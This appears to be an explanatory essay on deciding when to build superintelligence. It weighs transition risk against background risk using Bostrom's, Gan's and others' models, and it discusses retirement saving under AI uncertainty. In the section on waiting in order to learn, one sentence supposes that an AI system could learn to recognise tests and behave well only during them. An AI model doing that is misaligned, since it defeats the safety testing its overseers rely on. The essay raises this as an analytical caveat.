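Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid or a pandemic on Earth, but less reliably from hostile machines that could follow them. Superintelligence could make the world much safer if it did what people wanted. It could also speed up invention, and some inventions might be as dangerous as the easily made nuclear bombs that Bostrom imagines. A person who thinks a singularity is very unlikely needs another reason to expect the danger to pass.

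We don't need to be sure that the period of high risk will end. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.1% per century after this century, and a 90% chance that it never falls. Removing this century's risk is worth about 200 centuries in the first case and one in the second, which averages to about 21 centuries (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1). This reply to Thorstad isn't fanatical, because a 10% chance is well above any plausible threshold for ignoring small probabilities.

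Acting on small probabilities becomes fanatical if we keep lowering the probability and raising the stakes. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the risk falls to one in a billion per century would add 200,000 centuries to the expected length of our future, so nearly all of that length would come from a scenario we hardly believe in. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticizes a similar move by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who suggests that even a 1 in a trillion chance of a fantastically large future population would dominate the calculation. It objects that people who make such claims offer no substantial new argument for the probability. The same objection applies to the 1 in 1,000 figure above, which could as easily be 1 in a billion.

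## Choosing when to act and which future to plan for

Machines might far surpass us within twenty years, in a century or two, or never. Each possibility is too likely to ignore, and a plan that suits one can be useless or harmful in another.

### Whether to save for retirement

"Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). His advice suits only the future he expects, in which AI and robots make everything so cheap that savings don't matter. RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) also quotes his condition, "If any of the things that we've said are true". Someone who stops saving acts as if that condition were almost certain to be met.

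An invented example shows how certain a saver would have to be that her savings will become worthless before she should stop saving. A woman earns $60,000 a year and will work for another 25 years, then live for 25 years on a state pension of $15,000 a year and whatever she has saved. Her savings earn no interest, and a given percentage change in her spending always matters equally to her. If she is sure that Musk is wrong, she should save $22,500 a year, which lets her spend $37,500 every year. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that her savings will be worthless when she retires, she should still save $10,000 a year. She should save nothing only if she puts that chance at 75% or more.

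The possibility of abundance is therefore a reason to save less, but a weak reason to stop saving. If she saves $10,000 a year and turns out not to need it, she will have spent a sixth less than she could have while working. If she saves nothing and turns out to need savings, she will have to live on $15,000 a year.

Musk also overlooks a future in which AI makes the economy much richer but most of the gains go to shareholders. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, the columnist Allison Schrager (2026) expects AI to make Americans richer, and she has bet on it through an index fund. If she is right and no universal income follows, savings will matter more than usual.

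### Planning for a world without a singularity

Vinge was concerned about the opposite case, in which no singularity comes. In his 2007 talk he said that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical, because what comes after it is as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". But without one, he thought, planning beyond the next fifty years could have great practical importance. A government certain of a singularity by 2050 would see little point in storing nuclear waste safely for centuries, and if it was wrong, people in 2300 would have to deal with the leaks.

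A future can be worth some planning even if it isn't the most likely one. Vinge still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he made two practical suggestions in case it didn't happen. One was research into keeping people youthful for much longer, as they are in his Golden Age. The other was cheaper access to space. Putting a kilogram into low orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000 at the time, and he wanted governments to cut that at least tenfold before they began any big new crewed space programme.

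### Probability times difference made

How much effort each future deserves depends on its probability and on how much good the effort would do there. Multiplying the two gives each future a weight. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Singularity soon | Singularity late | No singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Difference made per unit of work | 4 | 1 | 2 |
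| Weight | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A late singularity is the most likely of the three but has the lowest weight. Work on it today may achieve little, because people closer to the event will know what the machines are like and will have time to prepare. But if a singularity comes soon, nobody will be able to make up for work we leave undone now.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has studied how to allocate work on such risks over time, argues for this reason that we may be neglecting the case in which AI comes soon, even if it is fairly unlikely. In the table, work on an early singularity is better than work for a world without one if the probability of an early singularity is above 15%.

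Returns usually diminish as more people work on a problem, so it is better to spread effort across the possible futures. If returns were constant, all the effort should go to the future with the highest weight. If each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the best shares are proportional to the weights, which gives 55% for an early singularity, 18% for a late one and 27% for no singularity. If returns diminish more slowly, so that four times the effort does twice as much good, the best shares are 73%, 8% and 18%.

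These shares apply to society as a whole. Millions of people already plan pensions, dams and power stations for a world without a singularity, so one more researcher may do more good by preparing for an early singularity than you would expect from the shares alone.

Some actions help in every future. If such an action makes a difference of 1.5 in each one, its weight is 1.5, which is more than any of the specialised work in the table, although specialised work does better in two of the three futures. Better defences against pandemics might be an example, because they would be useful whether or not machines became superintelligent. However, an action that helps in every future may help only slightly. If it makes a difference of 0.5 in each, preparing for an early singularity is more than twice as good.

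The table also assumes that work on the wrong future does no harm. If preparing for an early singularity did one unit of damage in each of the other two futures, its weight would fall from 1.2 to 0.5, slightly below that of work for a world without a singularity. For example, a foundation that spends its whole endowment by 2030 would have nothing left for a crisis in 2060. Bostrom (2026) gives another example in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing the people who made them, and later warnings will be harder to make.

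### Preparations that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that we can leave some problems for a safe superintelligence to solve, but not all of them. Some will arise before we have machines we can trust with them, and some opportunities will have passed by then. The challenges they discuss include highly destructive technologies, ways of concentrating power, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space.

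If a small group used AI to seize control of a country in 2030, nobody with power there would want a better constitution by the time a trustworthy superintelligence could recommend one. An agreement to share the wealth from AI may also be easier to reach before people know who will have it. By contrast, a cure for a rare disease will be just as possible after a singularity as before, though patients will suffer in the meantime.

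This distinction helps us estimate how much difference a project makes. Before assigning it a 4 or a 1, we can ask what would be lost if people started it five years later. With safeguards against a coup, we might lose everything, while many kinds of scientific research might only be set back by five years.

### How long to wait before building

People may be able to choose when a singularity happens, as well as predict it. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk, which is the one-off danger of creating superintelligence. But it also exposes us for longer to background risk, the yearly danger from everything else, such as nuclear war.

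Suppose the transition risk is 10% today and shrinks steadily by about a tenth a year, so that after t years it is 0.1e^(−0.1t). Suppose also that the background risk is 0.1% a year, and that it ends once superintelligence has arrived safely. Humanity has to survive t years of background risk and then the transition. The chance of surviving both is

P(t) = e^(−0.001t) × (1 − 0.1e^(−0.1t)).

It is worth waiting a little longer as long as the transition risk falls by more than the wait costs. Call the transition risk r. Over a short time dt, safety research lowers it by 0.1r dt. The background risk meanwhile costs 0.001(1 − r) dt, because a disaster during the wait matters only if the transition would have gone well. At the best moment to build, the two are equal:

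0.1r = 0.001(1 − r), so r = 0.001/0.101, or about 1%.

The transition risk falls from 10% to this level in 10 × ln 10.1 years, or about 23.

Humanity then has a 96.7% chance of surviving, compared with 90% if it builds superintelligence at once. The exact date hardly matters, since any delay between 15 and 35 years gives at least a 96.2% chance. Changing the assumptions affects the result much more, as the table shows.

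| Change to the example | Best delay | Transition risk when we build | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 years | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| Transition risk starts at 50% | 39 years | 1.0% | 95.2% |
| Transition risk starts at 1% | 5 weeks | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Background risk is 1% a year | 11 months | 9.1% | 90.0% |
| Background risk is 0.01% a year | 46 years | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| Transition risk shrinks at 50% a year | 8 years | 0.2% | 99.0% |
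| Transition risk shrinks at 2% a year | 37 years | 4.8% | 91.8% |
| Transition risk shrinks at 1% a year | 10 years | 9.1% | 90.0% |

As safety research gets slower, the best delay first gets longer and then shorter. When research progresses at 2% a year, we need a long time to make the transition much safer, but at 1% a year waiting adds so little safety that it soon stops being worth the background risk.

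A background risk of 0.1% a year is probably too high if it means human extinction. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave extinction a 6% chance by 2100, or about 0.08% a year, including the danger from AI. The superforecasters' figure was much lower. With a lower background risk, we should wait longer.

In the model, giving up superintelligence for good is never the best choice. The model assumes that nothing else can end the background risk, so a civilisation that waited forever would eventually die out. If people could make themselves safe in another way, such as by getting rid of nuclear weapons and learning to stop any pandemic, they would have much less reason to accept even a 1% transition risk.

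Background risk may also depend on how advanced our technology is. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that if danger depends only on the level of technology, slowing down to be safe is a mistake, because it keeps us at the dangerous levels for longer. If civilisation spends 100 years at a level with a 0.1% yearly risk, it has a 9.5% chance of disaster, and getting through in 50 years cuts this to 4.9%. But hurrying doesn't reduce transition risk, and it leaves less time for safety research.

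### Counting the people who die while we wait

A delay of 23 years is short for humanity but very long for an 80-year-old. Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, which he models as a 2.5% chance of dying each year. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

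If the only choices were to build superintelligence now or never, and it had a probability x of killing everyone, building it would lengthen the average life whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. This startling figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait for safety research. These are some of the delays that maximize the average number of years people have left.

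| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If the transition risk is 10% and shrinks as in the earlier example, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to build at once. Cutting the risk to 1% would take 23 years, and in his model about 44% of the people now alive would die during that wait, which for them outweighs the added safety. At this rate of safety progress, the best time to build under his formula is as soon as the risk is below about 19%, while under the model that counts only humanity's survival it is when the risk reaches 1%. People who agree about every danger can therefore disagree by decades about when to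 build, because they disagree about whose interests count.

Other assumptions change the best delay by less. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months. If people care 3% less about each later year, it rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it drops to zero. If an extra year also matters somewhat less to people who already have many, it is about a year.

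Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing there ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In one of his scenarios, general AI is five years away. Once it exists, its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year and 10% for five years after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. Both pauses end exactly when he assumes safety research slows down, so the results are a good argument for pausing while research is going unusually well, but not evidence that such a period would last months rather than years.

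Calculations like these are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to another of Jones's models, in which AI raises both economic growth and the risk of extinction. An August 2025 update reported that an error had caused the code to miss some of the best solutions. The corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

#### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

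In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many living people care about them, and that he measures people's wellbeing instead of asking what they want. Haggstrom suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions this.

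In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. This is a little unfair, since earlier generations had no technology with a serious chance of providing it. But if people in 1800 had had a machine that was equally likely to make them live for 1,400 years or kill everyone, they should have switched it on according to Bostrom's simplest calculation, which gives no weight to the people, including us, who might then never have been born.

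Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse this ethical view as a whole, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal illness, and says we can estimate a patient's odds and still leave the decision to the patient. The comparison only partly answers the complaint about consent, because a patient can refuse an operation even if others accept it. Another participant defends Bostrom's focus on living people by pointing to falling birth rates and how little anyone spends on the distant future. This is fair evidence that people put themselves and their families first, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to extinction.

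Treatments for ageing would bring the two sides closer together. Bostrom notes that if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence, then delaying superintelligence by 50 years might lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than 10 years would now. Vinge recommended research on ageing for a world without a singularity, so it would be useful in all three futures.

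### Waiting in order to learn

The models above assume a date chosen in advance, but people can also wait, learn something and then decide. Suppose a new system is equally likely to carry a 2% or a 40% risk of catastrophe. Launching it now carries an average risk of 21%. If a year of testing would show for certain which risk it carries, its developers could launch it only if the risk was 2%. Seen from today, there is a 50% chance that they launch it, so the chance of a launch that ends in catastrophe is 1%. Waiting a year adds only 0.1% of background risk in the earlier example. If the risk turned out to be 40%, the developers would still have to make the system safer or do without it.

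Real tests are less informative. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 40% risk passes 60% of the time. In the example, one pass lowers the estimated risk only from 21% to about 16%. Ten passes in a row lower it to 2.3% if the tests are independent. They wouldn't be if the system had learned to recognise tests and behave well during them.

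With repeated tests of this kind, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it fails. In Bostrom's scenario where general AI is five years away and nobody initially knows how dangerous it is, testing increases the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people find out sooner that some systems are fairly safe.

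How much a month of safety research reduces the danger also matters, and nobody has measured it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the danger of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. In his scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the most advanced model would be 57 times too dangerous without more safety research. The danger would have to be halved 5.8 times, which would take about 17 months if each halving took 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any plan.

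Gan also points out a drawback of saving the pause for the end, as Bostrom recommends. Safety research may be more productive on a more advanced model, but companies would have to run all the earlier models without its results, and one of those models could cause a catastrophe before the pause begins. Gan examines a plan in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety and then develops AI along the path it would otherwise have taken. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, he puts the chance of catastrophe at 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, but they show that if the danger from earlier models is large, much of the pause should come early.

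All of this assumes that whoever waits will still be able to choose later. In finance, someone who can put off an irreversible investment should usually wait when the outcome is very uncertain. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up instead, and explains that each fears the other will move first. A leading company can pause for as long as its lead lasts, which Bostrom puts at a few months at most. Anthropic's six-week delay fits within such a lead. A wait of 23 years would need the cooperation of every country able to build superintelligence, and a new generation of leaders would have to renew that cooperation.
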